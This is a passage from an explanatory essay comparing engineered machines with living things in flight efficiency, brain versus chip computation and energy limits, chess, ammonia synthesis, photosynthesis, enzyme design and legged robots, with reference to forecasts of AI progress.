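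The same formula suggests that much of the albatross's lead comes from the wind. MacKay lists a lift-to-drag ratio of 20 for an albatross and 18 for an early 747, so their shapes are about equally good. If the bird's muscles were as efficient as a jet engine, it would also score about 0.68 in still air, but its actual score is two to four times higher. The formula is a simplification and the estimate of the bird's energy use is uncertain, but the albatross and the airliner may well score about the same in powered flight.

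The monarch's score depends even more on soaring. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) gives a high estimate that assumes the butterfly soars 85% of the time and a low one that assumes it soars half the time. The researchers could not find the monarch's energy use in flight, so they used a figure for another kind of butterfly and called the results very rough. Their numbers for powered flight alone imply about 0.06 to 0.09 kg·m/J, which is no better than a paramotor and far worse than an airliner.

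AI Impacts considered the comparison weak evidence about what evolution or engineers could achieve. The sample is small, and none of these flyers was designed purely to score well on either measure. The Gossamer Albatross had to carry a person, and the paramotor was competing for a record open only to paramotors. An albatross's body has many functions besides flight. Both engineering and evolution might produce far better scores with a design that had no other purpose.

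The researchers saw some significance in how close the scores are when mass is included. All eleven flyers fall within two orders of magnitude, compared with more than eight on distance alone. They took this as a sign that performance has a natural range and that further effort would not improve it much. MacKay's formula supports this, because the engine and the shape are the only parts of it that engineers can improve. He estimated that two known improvements, wings that blend into the body and suction that smooths the airflow, would reduce energy use by only 7.5% to 9% each.

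Progress in these scores also slowed. The middle estimate rose ninefold in about 40 years, from 0.042 kg·m/J for the Wright Flyer of 1903 to 0.38 for the P-51 Mustang, a fighter plane of the 1940s. The 747-400 came more than 40 years after the Mustang, and its middle estimate is 0.61, only 1.6 times as high. These planes had different purposes, so this is not a clean trend, but one would expect this kind of slowdown near a physical limit.

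### Speed, load, altitude and range

Efficiency is only part of what people want from an aircraft. Machines outperform birds and insects on every measure of absolute performance that airlines and air forces usually care about, though by very different amounts.

Aircraft surpass birds and insects most in the load they can carry. A fully laden 747 weighs about 363 tonnes, and MacKay put the cargo of a full freighter at about a third of that, or 120 tonnes. The albatross in his comparison weighs 8 kg. The 747 cruises at about 560 miles per hour, while the albatross flies at 30 to 55. The plane is faster mainly because it is heavy for the size of its wings and flies where the air is about a third as dense as at sea level. Military jets are faster still, and in 1976 an American SR-71 set a speed record of about 2,200 miles per hour.

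Some birds fly about as high as airliners. In 1973 a vulture collided with an airliner over West Africa at roughly 11,300 metres. But a Soviet MiG-25 climbed to more than 37,000 metres in 1977.

Aircraft and birds are much closer in range. A 747 flew 16,560 km nonstop in March 1989. When MacKay wrote, the longest known nonstop flight by a bird was 11,000 km, made by a bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird that weighs about a kilogram. In 2022 another godwit flew about 13,500 km from Alaska to Tasmania.

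MacKay showed why birds and aircraft have such similar maximum ranges. Body fat and jet fuel contain about the same energy per kilogram, and dividing that energy by *g* gives a distance of about 4,000 km. A flyer's range, whatever its size, is this distance multiplied by its engine's efficiency, its lift-to-drag ratio and the share of its starting weight that is fuel. A flyer that starts out nearly half fuel, as a 747 does, can travel roughly 13,000 km. Engineers can extend this range considerably by raising the share of fuel, since a machine doesn't need to feed or reproduce. In 2006 Steve Fossett flew 41,467 km in the GlobalFlyer, a fragile aircraft that was 83% fuel at take-off and used the jet stream to go farther.

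### Engine power and the date of the first aeroplane

These comparisons describe what engineers eventually achieved. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, focuses more on the timing in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021). He argues that someone in the late 1800s could have predicted the date of the first aeroplane from one number, the power of an engine divided by its weight.

He first guessed that people achieved flight soon after their engines matched bird muscle on this measure. Halfway through a first draft, he looked up the Wright Flyer's engine and found that it was close to bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for engines from the whole period. The figures showed that engines improved steadily and that the first flights came at about the time they matched bird muscle.

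Power is force times speed, so in MacKay's formula the power needed to keep a kilogram in the air is *g* × *v* / (*L/D*), where *v* is the flying speed and *L/D* is the lift-to-drag ratio. At 14 metres per second, MacKay's best speed for an albatross, the bird's ratio of 20 requires about 7 watts of thrust power per kilogram. A machine with a ratio of 5 needs about 27 watts per kilogram at the same speed. An engine with four times the power for its weight can therefore keep a much less efficient design in the air.

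Kokotajlo called this using brute force in place of insight. He claimed that stronger engines increase the number of designs that work, so inventors find one sooner. He didn't mean that enough power makes a bad design work; Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have failed even with a hundred times the power.

In the analogy with AI, the size of a neural network and the length of its training correspond to engine power and weight. Kokotajlo treated a network as large as the human brain, trained for as long as a human lifetime, as the equivalent of an engine that matches bird muscle. In 2021 the biggest networks were about a thousandth of the brain's size. If flight is a good guide, developers who reached brain size and lifetime training would need only a few more years to work out the details, even if they still didn't understand the brain.

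Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many of the engines he read about. For most steam engines he had only the weight of the whole locomotive, and Kokotajlo guessed that the engine made up about half of it. The figure for bird muscle came from a single species. Kokotajlo thought that none of this would change the overall picture, since even a twofold error in the bird figure would move the date of parity only a little.

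A more serious difficulty is that people can fly with much weaker engines. Kokotajlo noted that human muscle produces about a tenth as much power per kilogram as bird muscle, yet in 1979 a cyclist pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the Channel. Its designers had better materials and knew much more about aerodynamics than the Wright brothers did. Flight therefore never physically required matching the power of bird muscle, and knowledge and power can substitute for each other. The date of the first aeroplane depended on both, and it came when engines were near parity with bird muscle partly because inventors in 1903 had limited knowledge of aerodynamics.

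### Control and the wind tunnel

Historians of aviation often say instead that the Wright brothers succeeded because they learned to control an aircraft when others could not, by studying how birds steer and testing their designs in a wind tunnel. Kokotajlo knew this account from a friend who had read a book on the subject. He replied that insight and experiment determined who invented the aeroplane, but engines determined the decade in which it was invented.

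His data can't show that, because they contain only one invention. Engines and knowledge of control both improved in the years before 1903, so either improvement could have been the one inventors needed. Separating their effects would require knowing how long other inventors would have taken with the same engines but without the Wrights' discoveries.

One of his examples shows how easily an outsider can underestimate the problem of control. To illustrate how simple a design could be with a powerful enough engine, he imagined a U-shaped craft with a low centre of gravity and a rotor on each tip. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not keep such a craft steady, so even with enough power to lift it, the pilot would still have needed a way to keep it upright. He wrote that the embarrassment made him take somewhat more seriously the idea that AI developers are missing important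 insights.

### Why an evolved design looks complicated

The other half of Kokotajlo's argument is that the brain would be complicated, efficient and poorly understood even if a simple neural network ten times its size could do the same work. He was answering the many people who expect human-level AI to take a long time because the brain has these traits. This half of the argument doesn't depend on the date of the first aeroplane.

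He gave several reasons. A brain ten times larger would need ten times the energy, make the animal less mobile and have trouble fitting through the birth canal, so selection favors intricate ways of getting more from a small brain. A longer childhood would provide more experience to learn from but also raise the risk of dying before reproducing, which favors inborn instincts. Selection already tests small refinements on millions of individuals, so it finds many of them without extra testing. An animal with great general intelligence but no inborn drives might not reproduce. Much of the brain's complexity may therefore serve to give the animal the right goals and contribute little to its abilities.

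Before people flew, observers could not explain how buzzards glided from horizon to horizon without moving their wings, because few realized that air also moves up and down. The Wrights managed to fly anyway. By AI Impacts' figures, the Wright Flyer was at least 20 times less efficient than an albatross when mass is taken into account. That inefficiency would be fatal to a bird but hardly mattered for a first flight.

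Anyone who argues that some property of the brain will delay AI has to show both that AI needs the property and that developers won't find it soon after they can train large enough networks. Kokotajlo thought the best candidate was sample efficiency, the ability to learn from little data, but that argument didn't convince him either. He thought someone in 1895 could have made an equally plausible case about energy efficiency or flight control and would have been wrong about both.

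This is a good answer to people who infer difficulty from complexity alone, but it does not show that a simple design for a mind exists. We know that a simple design for flight exists because people built one. Kokotajlo called flight weak evidence for his view of AI and wanted a more thorough study of other inventions with biological counterparts. If flight proved typical, he would count that as strong evidence that human-level AI was near.

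### Flying robots the size of insects

Very small aircraft also test the idea that flight follows soon after engines match muscle. Electric motors work well in drones the size of birds, and autonomous drones already race against human pilots. But in aircraft lighter than about a gram, these motors waste much of their power, so researchers use artificial muscles instead, such as piezoelectric strips, which bend when the voltage across them changes.

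*Untethered flight of an insect-sized flapping-wing microscale aerial vehicle* (Jafferis and Helbling, 2019) describes more than a decade of work on insect-sized flying robots at Harvard. In 2008 Rob Wood got one off the ground with an external power supply. In 2013 his group achieved controlled flight with the RoboBee, which weighed 80 milligrams and could carry only another 40. By 2019 the artificial muscles of the four-winged RoboBee X-Wing produced more lift for their mass than insect muscles do. The whole vehicle matched bees in lift per unit of power, at 2 to 2.5 grams per watt.

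The X-Wing robot still could not fly on a battery. The smallest battery on the market weighed six times as much as an earlier version could carry on top of its electronics. The researchers fitted the X-Wing with solar cells, and it flew without a wire, but only under lamps about three times as bright as sunlight.

A forecaster who applied Kokotajlo's rule to these muscles would have expected independent robot insects within a few years of 2019. The right variable is probably the power-to-weight ratio of the whole system, including its energy supply. *Thrust Regulation Through Wing Linkage Modulation on the Aerobat Platform* (2026) cites a review that identifies power storage, not the muscles, as the main obstacle to autonomous flight at this scale. But a forecaster has to choose the variable in advance, and muscle power looked like a reasonable choice.

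Control has also held these robots back, because they are so light that small disturbances throw them off course. Even tension in the power wire affects the 95-milligram robot in *Model-Reference Adaptive Flight Control of a 95-mg Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Aerial Robot* (2026). In *Aerobatic maneuvers in insect-scale flapping-wing aerial robots*, Hsiao, Tagliabue and colleagues (2025) made their robot much more agile, mainly by improving the controller. They wrote a program that plans each movement within the limits of the hardware, but it was too slow to run during flight, so they trained a small neural network to imitate it. The network takes a few microseconds per step.

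With this network in control, a 750-milligram robot reached 197 centimetres per second, while most earlier robots of this kind had stayed below 40. Its peak acceleration of 11.7 metres per second squared slightly exceeded the 10 or so that insects reach in sharp turns. It also turned ten somersaults in an 11-second flight, though an insect can complete one in 19 milliseconds. Unlike an insect, the robot relied on outside equipment. Cameras around the room tracked it, an external computer steered it and a wire supplied its power.

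A year later the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) moved the sensors and the computer on board. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot via Integrated Onboard Sensing* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 1.29-gram robot that carries 244 milligrams of electronics. The smallest previous flying robot with all its sensing and computing on board weighed 18 grams. The new robot hovered for ten seconds with a sideways error of about two centimetres. In a separate test, it flew around obstacles and landed on a sunflower. For that test it used an external computer and a person giving directions by joystick, whereas a fruit fly navigates on its own with about 140,000 neurons.

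Zewe (2026) reported in November, in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*, that the MIT robot still gets its power through a wire. Other groups have removed the wire in different ways. Sui, Yue and colleagues, in *Untethered subcentimeter flying robots* (2025), flew a 21-milligram robot powered by an alternating magnetic field from equipment outside it. *Habitat‐Specific Design Strategies for Untethered Soft Robots* describes a 1.8-gram vehicle that took off on power from radio waves, and the 4.21-gram CoulombFly, which sustained flight in natural sunlight. *An untethered sub-gram flapping-wing flight system achieves sustained self-stabilizing and altitude-controlled flight* reports longer flights by a machine that weighs less than a gram. Machines with ordinary motors are much heavier. The butterfly-shaped robot in *A 26-Gram Tailless Butterfly-Inspired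 Flapping-Wing Robot with Onboard Attitude Control* (2026) weighs more than 40 times as much as a monarch.

Hsiao and colleagues estimate that batteries and power electronics would add 1 to 1.5 grams to the MIT robot, roughly doubling its weight, and that the robot would have to be 15% to 35% larger to carry them. Its muscles use 2.04 watts to keep 1.29 grams in the air, or about 0.6 grams per watt. Bees lift three to four times as much per watt.

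## Computation and chemistry measured against brains and cells

Machines outperform organisms by a wider margin in arithmetic than in any aspect of flight. Suppose a person takes ten seconds to multiply two three-digit numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI laboratories have used heavily since 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations of similar precision every second, or 10¹⁶ in the same ten seconds. It also uses far less energy per operation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 200 joules in ten seconds. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts the H100 at about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, so 200 joules would be enough for nearly 3 × 10¹⁴ operations.

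However, brains did not evolve to do long multiplication, and most of those 200 joules go to other things. A fairer comparison would be based on how much computation a machine would need to do everything a brain does.

### Estimating the brain's computation

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four ways of answering the question. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. The second starts from a part of the brain whose job computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales up to the whole brain. The third derives an upper limit from the brain's energy use, because physics sets a minimum energy for certain operations. The fourth, which he discussed only briefly, uses the rate at which information moves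 around the brain.

Carlsmith relied mostly on the first method, which suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would suffice, and put the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. These numbers assume that the computer has enough memory, fast enough access to it, and the right software, which might be very hard to create. They are estimates of what would be sufficient, so a more efficient program might need much less.

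An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and draws 700 watts, 35 times the brain's 20 watts. At that efficiency, matching the brain's computation would take 7 watts if it required 10¹³ FLOP per second, and 70 kilowatts if it required 10¹⁷. These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the brain or the chip uses less energy for the same work, although the middle estimate of 10¹⁵ favors the brain.

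Newer chips have narrowed the gap, partly by using less precise numbers. Nvidia's Rubin accelerator, announced for 2026, performs about 35 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second when training, on roughly two kilowatts. That is between 10¹³ and 2 × 10¹³ operations per joule. If four-bit operations are precise enough, 10¹⁵ of them per second would take about 60 watts at this efficiency, roughly three times the brain's power.

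### Where the energy goes

A single operation uses about as much energy in a chip as in a brain. The table gives Ho and colleagues' figures for modern chips, in femtojoules (fJ, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules). The last row follows from an estimate in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023) that the brain uses 10 watts to perform perhaps 10¹⁴ operations per second at its synapses, the junctions between neurons.

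| Operation | Energy (fJ) |
|---|---|
| Switching one logic gate | 0.1–100 |
| One 16-bit arithmetic operation | about 150 |
| Sending one bit across a chip | 600 |
| Fetching one bit from main memory | about 5,000 |
| One operation at a synapse | about 100 |

Fetching a 16-bit number from main memory takes about 500 times as much energy as multiplying it. A synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the brain doesn't need to fetch it from a separate memory. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and the brain, estimated in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that a graphics chip simulating a network as large as the brain would use almost 3 kilojoules each time it read all the connections. At 100 readings per second, that is almost 300 kilowatts. Chips avoid most of this energy use by using each fetched number many times, for instance by running many copies of the same network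 together.

Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, write that brains use orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems to learn and adapt over a lifetime. A rough calculation supports this. In a billion seconds, or about 32 years, a 20-watt brain uses 2 × 10¹⁰ joules. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, Patel's figure for GPT-4, would take at least 1.4 × 10¹³ joules on H100s, about 700 times as much. But a laboratory can copy a trained system, while each person has to learn from scratch. If the system does the work of more than 700 people, its training used less energy than their learning did.

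### Speed and errors

Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times per second and send signals at up to 100 metres per second. Cannell noted that chips are about a million times faster at both. He attributed the brain's slowness to the energy that higher speeds require. An artificial brain that used 10 watts at 1,000 cycles per second would use about 10 kilowatts at a million cycles and 10 megawatts at a billion.

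Chips also make far fewer errors. Heat moves electric charges around at random, and the chance that it flips a stored bit is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that holds the bit in place, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature, *kT* is about 0.026 electronvolts (eV). The brain works at about 70 millivolts, so a single charge has 0.07 eV and the formula gives an error rate of 6% or 7%. At one volt, it gives less than one error in 10¹⁶.

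The brain makes up for this by using many charges at once. Random errors partly cancel out, so the precision of a signal grows with the square root of the number of charges. With 100,000 charges, a synapse can distinguish about 300 levels, roughly as many as an 8-bit number. Neural networks also work well with 8-bit or even 4-bit numbers, so AI developers have given up much of the accuracy that distinguishes computers from brains in return for more operations per joule.

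Yudkowsky considers the speed of chips a great advantage. In a passage that Cannell quotes, he argues that a builder who can run a billion sequential steps per second can achieve general intelligence with fewer total operations than one limited to 100 steps per second. A fast serial machine can imitate a parallel one, but not the reverse. Cannell replied that a chip with 100 billion transistors wastes nearly all of them if it does one thing at a time. Most recent progress in AI has come from systems that run in parallel, as the brain does, which supports Cannell about current hardware but doesn't rule out a better serial method.

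### Chess

Yudkowsky cites the progress of chess machines as evidence of how much ability can increase with more computation. Chess is useful here because games against people clearly show when machines caught up. Claude Shannon described how to program a computer for chess in 1950, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. By that measure, machines took 47 years to catch up.

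Deep Blue won largely by brute force. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002), a paper by its builders, reports that the machine examined about 126 million positions per second on average in its longer searches. Kasparov could consider perhaps a few per second. But in 2009 Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires at a grandmaster's level while examining fewer than 20,000 positions per second. Better rules for choosing and judging positions made up for examining over 99.9% fewer of them per second.

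Machines passed people at chess first in absolute performance and about 12 years later in energy efficiency, through both better chips and better software. The second date is based on a tournament played by a phone, which uses a few watts, less than a brain. The date is approximate because the phone played only ten games, mostly against opponents well below Kasparov's standard.

The number of positions a chess program examines can also be a misleading measure of how much computation it uses. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, examined about 60,000 positions per second when it beat Stockfish, a leading program that examined about 60 million. But AlphaZero evaluated each position with a neural network, which takes far more arithmetic, and ran on specialized chips, so it did not necessarily use less computation.

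Cannell doubts that games like Go are good evidence about intelligence in general. The rules of Go fit in a tiny program, so a small, fast network can learn everything it needs, and most of a brain's capacity is wasted. AlphaZero also trained on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. He expects the brain's size to matter in the much more complicated real world. A reader objected that machines had also beaten people at Dota 2, a far more complex game than chess. If the simplicity of the games explained the machines' advantage, that advantage should have shrunk as the games became more complex. Neither side said how complex a task has to be before a large brain is an advantage, so the explanation is hard to test.

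### How close the brain is to physical limits

Forecasters care about the brain's efficiency because it affects how much hardware could improve after AI systems reach the human level. In Cannell's framing, if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limits on energy efficiency, engineers could expect to improve hardware by about that much after matching it. At the rate of progress at the time, that would take perhaps two decades, and automated research might make it much faster. If the brain is already near those limits, engineers will have made most of the possible improvement by the time they match it.

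Yudkowsky thinks there is a lot of room to improve on the brain. In a passage that Cannell quotes, he estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit for its temperature, because a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of its fibers before it can fire again. ATP synthase, the rotating molecule Yudkowsky used as an example of an evolved wheel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it has had over 1.5 billion years to evolve.

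Under the limit derived by the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, or about 0.018 eV at room temperature. Cannell argues that a real computer can't get close to this limit, because a reliable bit needs up to 1 eV, and he thinks every nanometre of wire needs a similar amount of energy to pass the bit on. For all the brain's wiring, at about 10 bits per second, that comes to roughly 1 watt. He adds the synapses, which need around 100,000 charges at about 0.1 eV each to multiply with 8-bit precision. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second, they use about another 0.1 to 1 watt. Since he estimates that the brain uses 10 watts, he concludes that it is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for its size.

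*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. Holding a reliable bit in place takes a lot of energy, but a machine can in principle recover most of it when it erases the bit. Physics doesn't require multiplication to be analog, and a digital device could multiply two 8-bit numbers using less than 0.32 eV, compared with the 6,000 eV that DaemonicSigil attributes to Cannell's method. Moving information also has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy.

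Cannell replied in the comments on the post that he meant only conventional computers, which lose each bit's energy as heat when they erase it, and agreed that he should say so more carefully. *Reversible* computers, which would recover that energy, might do far better, but he doubted that they would be practical at room temperature. The two writers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, because DaemonicSigil is right about the laws of physics and Cannell's claim is about engineering.

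Cannell's argument about wires has a serious problem even as engineering. Byrnes, who has a doctorate in physics, objected in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that the voltage in a typical wire on a chip rises along the whole length at practically the same time, so the wire isn't a row of nanometre-long elements that copy a bit from one to the next. He attributes the losses to the difference between the voltages that transistors and wires need. An ordinary transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, while a wire could carry a clear signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and the energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so wires lose (500/0.7)², or about 500,000, times as much energy as they need to.

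Engineers could avoid this energy loss by raising the voltage just before each transistor or by finding a switch that works at a millivolt. Byrnes lists several approaches that he thinks are physically sound, including tiny mechanical switches, and some have worked in laboratories. He doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon, because a manufacturer would have to make billions of them cheaply and without defects. His calculation also explains why Cannell's supposed limit is close to the losses in real chips. Both are close to the energy needed to send signals at an ordinary transistor's voltage.

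Two physicists whom Carlsmith consulted were also skeptical that the brain is near the fundamental limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected nerve signals to be very far from it, since a neuron uses complicated machinery to send a single bit. Cells make proteins very efficiently by contrast, he said. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near Landauer's limit. However, the axon, the long fiber that carries a neuron's signals, may already be about as small as physics allows, according to Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better*. A design can thus be near the limit for its materials even when other materials would allow a much better one.

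### Room for better chips

Ho and colleagues estimated the limit for conventional chips directly. Their formula is

energy per operation = *N* × *Q* + *N* × *C* × *L* × *V*²

where *N* is the number of transistors that switch in one operation, *Q* the heat from each switch, *C* the capacitance of a wire per unit of length, *L* the average length of a wire and *V* the voltage. The first term covers the transistors and the second the wires. They gave each quantity a plausible range, such as 30 to 3,000 transistors and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, and calculated the result for many random combinations.

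The middle estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. They assumed that the energy of an operation grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. On that basis, the limit is about 200 times the efficiency of the H100. It is also a little over 200 times Rubin's actual four-bit efficiency, because real chips save less energy from lower precision than the rule implies.

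A chip at this limit could perform about 9 × 10¹⁶ four-bit operations per second on 20 watts, the power the brain uses. That is more than 90 times Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain. With 16-bit operations, the chip's rate would be about six times that estimate. Conventional hardware could therefore exceed the brain's energy efficiency by one or two orders of magnitude, much less than Yudkowsky's factor of half a million. This supports Cannell's practical conclusion, even though Byrnes's objection undermines part of Cannell's reasoning.

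Gains beyond that would require a different kind of computer. Ho and colleagues left out reversible designs, optical wiring and chips that compute inside their memory. Progress on reversible computing may have been slow partly because so few people have worked on it. Michael Frank, one of its main researchers, estimated in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing. Automated researchers could make up for the shortage of people, but they would still need factories to test and produce their designs.

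Energy is only part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 worth of electricity in five years. If chips became ten times cheaper to make, a laboratory could afford several times as much computation without any gain in efficiency. It could also build more power stations. A limit on operations per joule therefore does not prevent total computing power from growing, though electricity becomes a larger share of the cost as chips get cheaper. The limit also does not determine how much better the software could become.

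### Ammonia

Chemical engineering can be compared with the work of enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in cells. Ammonia is a good first case because factories and microbes both make it from nitrogen gas. Nitrogen makes up most of the air, but one of the strongest bonds in chemistry holds its atoms in pairs, and plants can't use it until something breaks that bond.

Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia with an enzyme called nitrogenase. Factories make ammonia with the Haber-Bosch process, which passes nitrogen and hydrogen over an iron catalyst at 400 to 500 °C and at least 100 times atmospheric pressure. Fritz Haber began studying the reaction in 1904, and the chemical company BASF opened a factory in 1913. Those nine years are one of the shortest times in the record for human engineering to catch up with evolution.

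Factories have higher throughput than cells. A molecule of the microbial enzyme nitrogenase makes a few molecules of ammonia per second, while a large factory makes around 3,000 tonnes per day. The ammonia industry converts roughly as much nitrogen each year as all the microbes on land.

Factories probably also use less energy than the enzyme nitrogenase, despite running at high temperature and pressure. The best ones use about 28 gigajoules per tonne of ammonia, or roughly 480 kilojoules per mole (a fixed number of molecules, which for ammonia weighs 17 grams). Nitrogenase uses eight molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier, to make each molecule of ammonia. At about 50 kilojoules per mole of ATP, that is 400 kilojoules per mole of ammonia. It also uses four high-energy electrons per molecule, which add roughly 440 kilojoules. The enzyme's total is therefore nearly twice the factory's,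 although energy is counted slightly differently in the two figures.

Bacteria do much better on the other two measures. They work at ordinary temperature and pressure, though many have to shield the enzyme from oxygen, which destroys it. A large ammonia factory costs a billion dollars or more, while a bacterium builds its own equipment out of sugar, water and minerals.

### Sunlight

Ordinary solar panels turn 20% or more of the energy in sunlight into electricity, while most crops store 1% or less of it over a year. These figures are not directly comparable, because plant material keeps for months and a panel's current must be used at once. Blankenship and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing Photosynthetic and Photovoltaic Efficiencies and Recognizing the Potential for Improvement*, made the products more alike by assuming that the panel's current splits water to make hydrogen. The panel was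 still more efficient over a whole year, though photosynthesis came within a factor of two or three for short periods under the best conditions.

A modern solar panel with 22% efficiency powering a water-splitting device with 70% efficiency would store about 15% of the sunlight's energy in hydrogen. Photosynthesis can theoretically store at most about 4.6% in crops such as wheat and 6% in crops such as maize, so no improvement within its existing design would reach 15%.

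Cannell cites a much closer result to show that biology is efficient. The best research solar cells reach 47.6% efficiency, and one experiment with the alga *Chlorella* reached 46.8%. He calls both impractical and admits that he picked the example to suit his case. The alga's figure is so far above the usual ceiling for photosynthesis that the experiment can't have measured efficiency in full sunlight in the same way. He also makes a more informative comparison. Chlorophyll stores about 28% of the light's energy in short-lived molecules, slightly more than a typical panel turns into electricity. The plant then loses most of that energy as it makes sugar and keeps itself alive.

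Leaves take far less energy to build than solar panels. A square metre of leaf has perhaps 70 grams of dry matter, containing about a megajoule of energy. A panel of the same size takes roughly a gigajoule to make, about 1,000 times as much, because manufacturers have to melt and purify silicon at well over 1,000 °C. Christiano thought human products were furthest behind biological ones in manufacturing energy. However, a panel recovers the energy used to make it in about a year, and then works for another 25 or so.

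### Designed enzymes and directed evolution

Engineers have also tried to make better enzymes. Biochemists often measure an enzyme by how many molecules it converts per second when it has as many as it can handle, and by its catalytic efficiency, which describes how well it works when molecules are scarce. A typical natural enzyme converts about ten molecules per second and has a catalytic efficiency of about 10⁵ M⁻¹s⁻¹ (per unit of concentration per second). The fastest convert around a million molecules per second, and the most efficient reach 10⁸ or 10⁹ M⁻¹s⁻¹, at which point they react with nearly every molecule that drifts into them.

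Designers have now matched the typical enzyme in at least one reaction. *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (Listov et al., 2025) describes proteins designed on a computer for a simple test reaction. One of them converted 2.8 molecules per second with a catalytic efficiency of 12,700 M⁻¹s⁻¹, about 100 times better than earlier computer designs. One further change to the design raised the rate to 30 per second and the efficiency above 10⁵ M⁻¹s⁻¹. Even before that change, the protein was stable above 85 °C, which most natural enzymes would not be.

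The comparison favors the designers, because Kemp elimination is a fairly easy reaction that no natural enzyme is known to have evolved for. Lauko and colleagues (2025), in *Computational design of serine hydrolases*, designed enzymes for a type of reaction that natural enzymes do perform, and reached an efficiency of about 2 × 10⁵. But their test molecules break apart easily, while natural enzymes of the same family can cut the much tougher bonds that hold proteins together. Evolved enzymes are still faster on difficult reactions. A catalyst changes how fast a reaction goes, not how much energy it needs, so neither side has an advantage in the energy of the reaction itself.

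For most of the past 30 years, engineers got better results by imitating natural selection. In *directed evolution*, they start with an enzyme that does the job slightly, make thousands of copies of its gene with random errors, and put the copies into bacteria, which produce the variants. They test each variant, keep the best and repeat. Frances Arnold, who won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2018, used it in the early 1990s on an enzyme that digests milk protein. In a solvent that nearly stops the natural enzyme from working, a variant produced after three rounds was 256 times as active.

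Directed evolution is fast because it skips the slowest part of natural selection, the spread of a beneficial mutation through a population. In Yudkowsky's example, a mutation with a 3% advantage takes 875 generations to spread, if it spreads at all. An engineer who can measure a 3% improvement can make the improved variant the parent of the whole next generation, which may take a week or two. The engineer also chooses what to select for, so an enzyme can improve at something that would never help a bacterium survive.

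Directed evolution, like natural selection, has to start from something that already works, and computer design can supply that starting point. The first successful designs for Kemp elimination, in 2008, were poor enzymes until directed evolution improved them more than a hundredfold. The later designs by Listov and colleagues were important partly because they did not need directed evolution.

### Machinery that copies itself

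Researchers make even fully designed enzymes in living cells. They put the gene into bacteria, which build the protein with ribosomes, the evolved machines whose efficiency impressed Wolpert. Engineers have no method as cheap for assembling several hundred amino acids in an exact order. Designed enzymes therefore cost about as much to produce as natural ones, and they work under similarly mild conditions.

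Cells cost little to produce because they copy themselves. The gut bacterium *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, so one cell could have a billion descendants in ten hours if the food lasted. Cannell says cells replicate at close to the thermodynamic limit. No factory can build a second factory without outside suppliers and workers, which is why ammonia plants and solar panels are expensive per unit of equipment even when they outperform living things at the same task.

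AI has this advantage for its software but not for its hardware. A laboratory can copy a trained system in minutes, whereas a person takes about two decades to raise and educate. But the chips that run the copies come from factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build. If AI systems become able to do research, their number could grow quickly until they fill the available chips. After that, it could grow only as fast as the industry makes more chips or the software becomes more efficient.

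## Perception and movement measured against animals

Engineers have outdone organisms at carrying loads through the air, doing arithmetic and making ammonia, but they are commonly said to have fallen short in perception and movement. The fullest comparison of movement on land is *Why animals can outrun robots* (Burden, Libby and colleagues, 2024), which compares the performance of whole robots and whole animals, and then of their parts. The paper uses "running" to mean any movement on legs, including walking and jumping.

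### Whole robots against whole animals

Burden and colleagues judged runners by range, agility and robustness. Range is how far a runner travels on its own in a given environment. Agility includes speed, jumping height and how quickly it turns. Robustness is how well a runner maintains its range and agility when its body or the ground changes.

The record for range belonged to Ranger, a walking robot from Cornell University that covered 65 km in 31 hours on one battery charge. It used half as much energy as a walking person to move each unit of its weight a given distance, but a person could have kept walking long after its battery ran out. To achieve this range, its builders devoted 23% of its mass to batteries, compared with an average of 9% in four other robots. They also sacrificed stability. Ranger walked on a smooth track, where a small rock could have tripped it.

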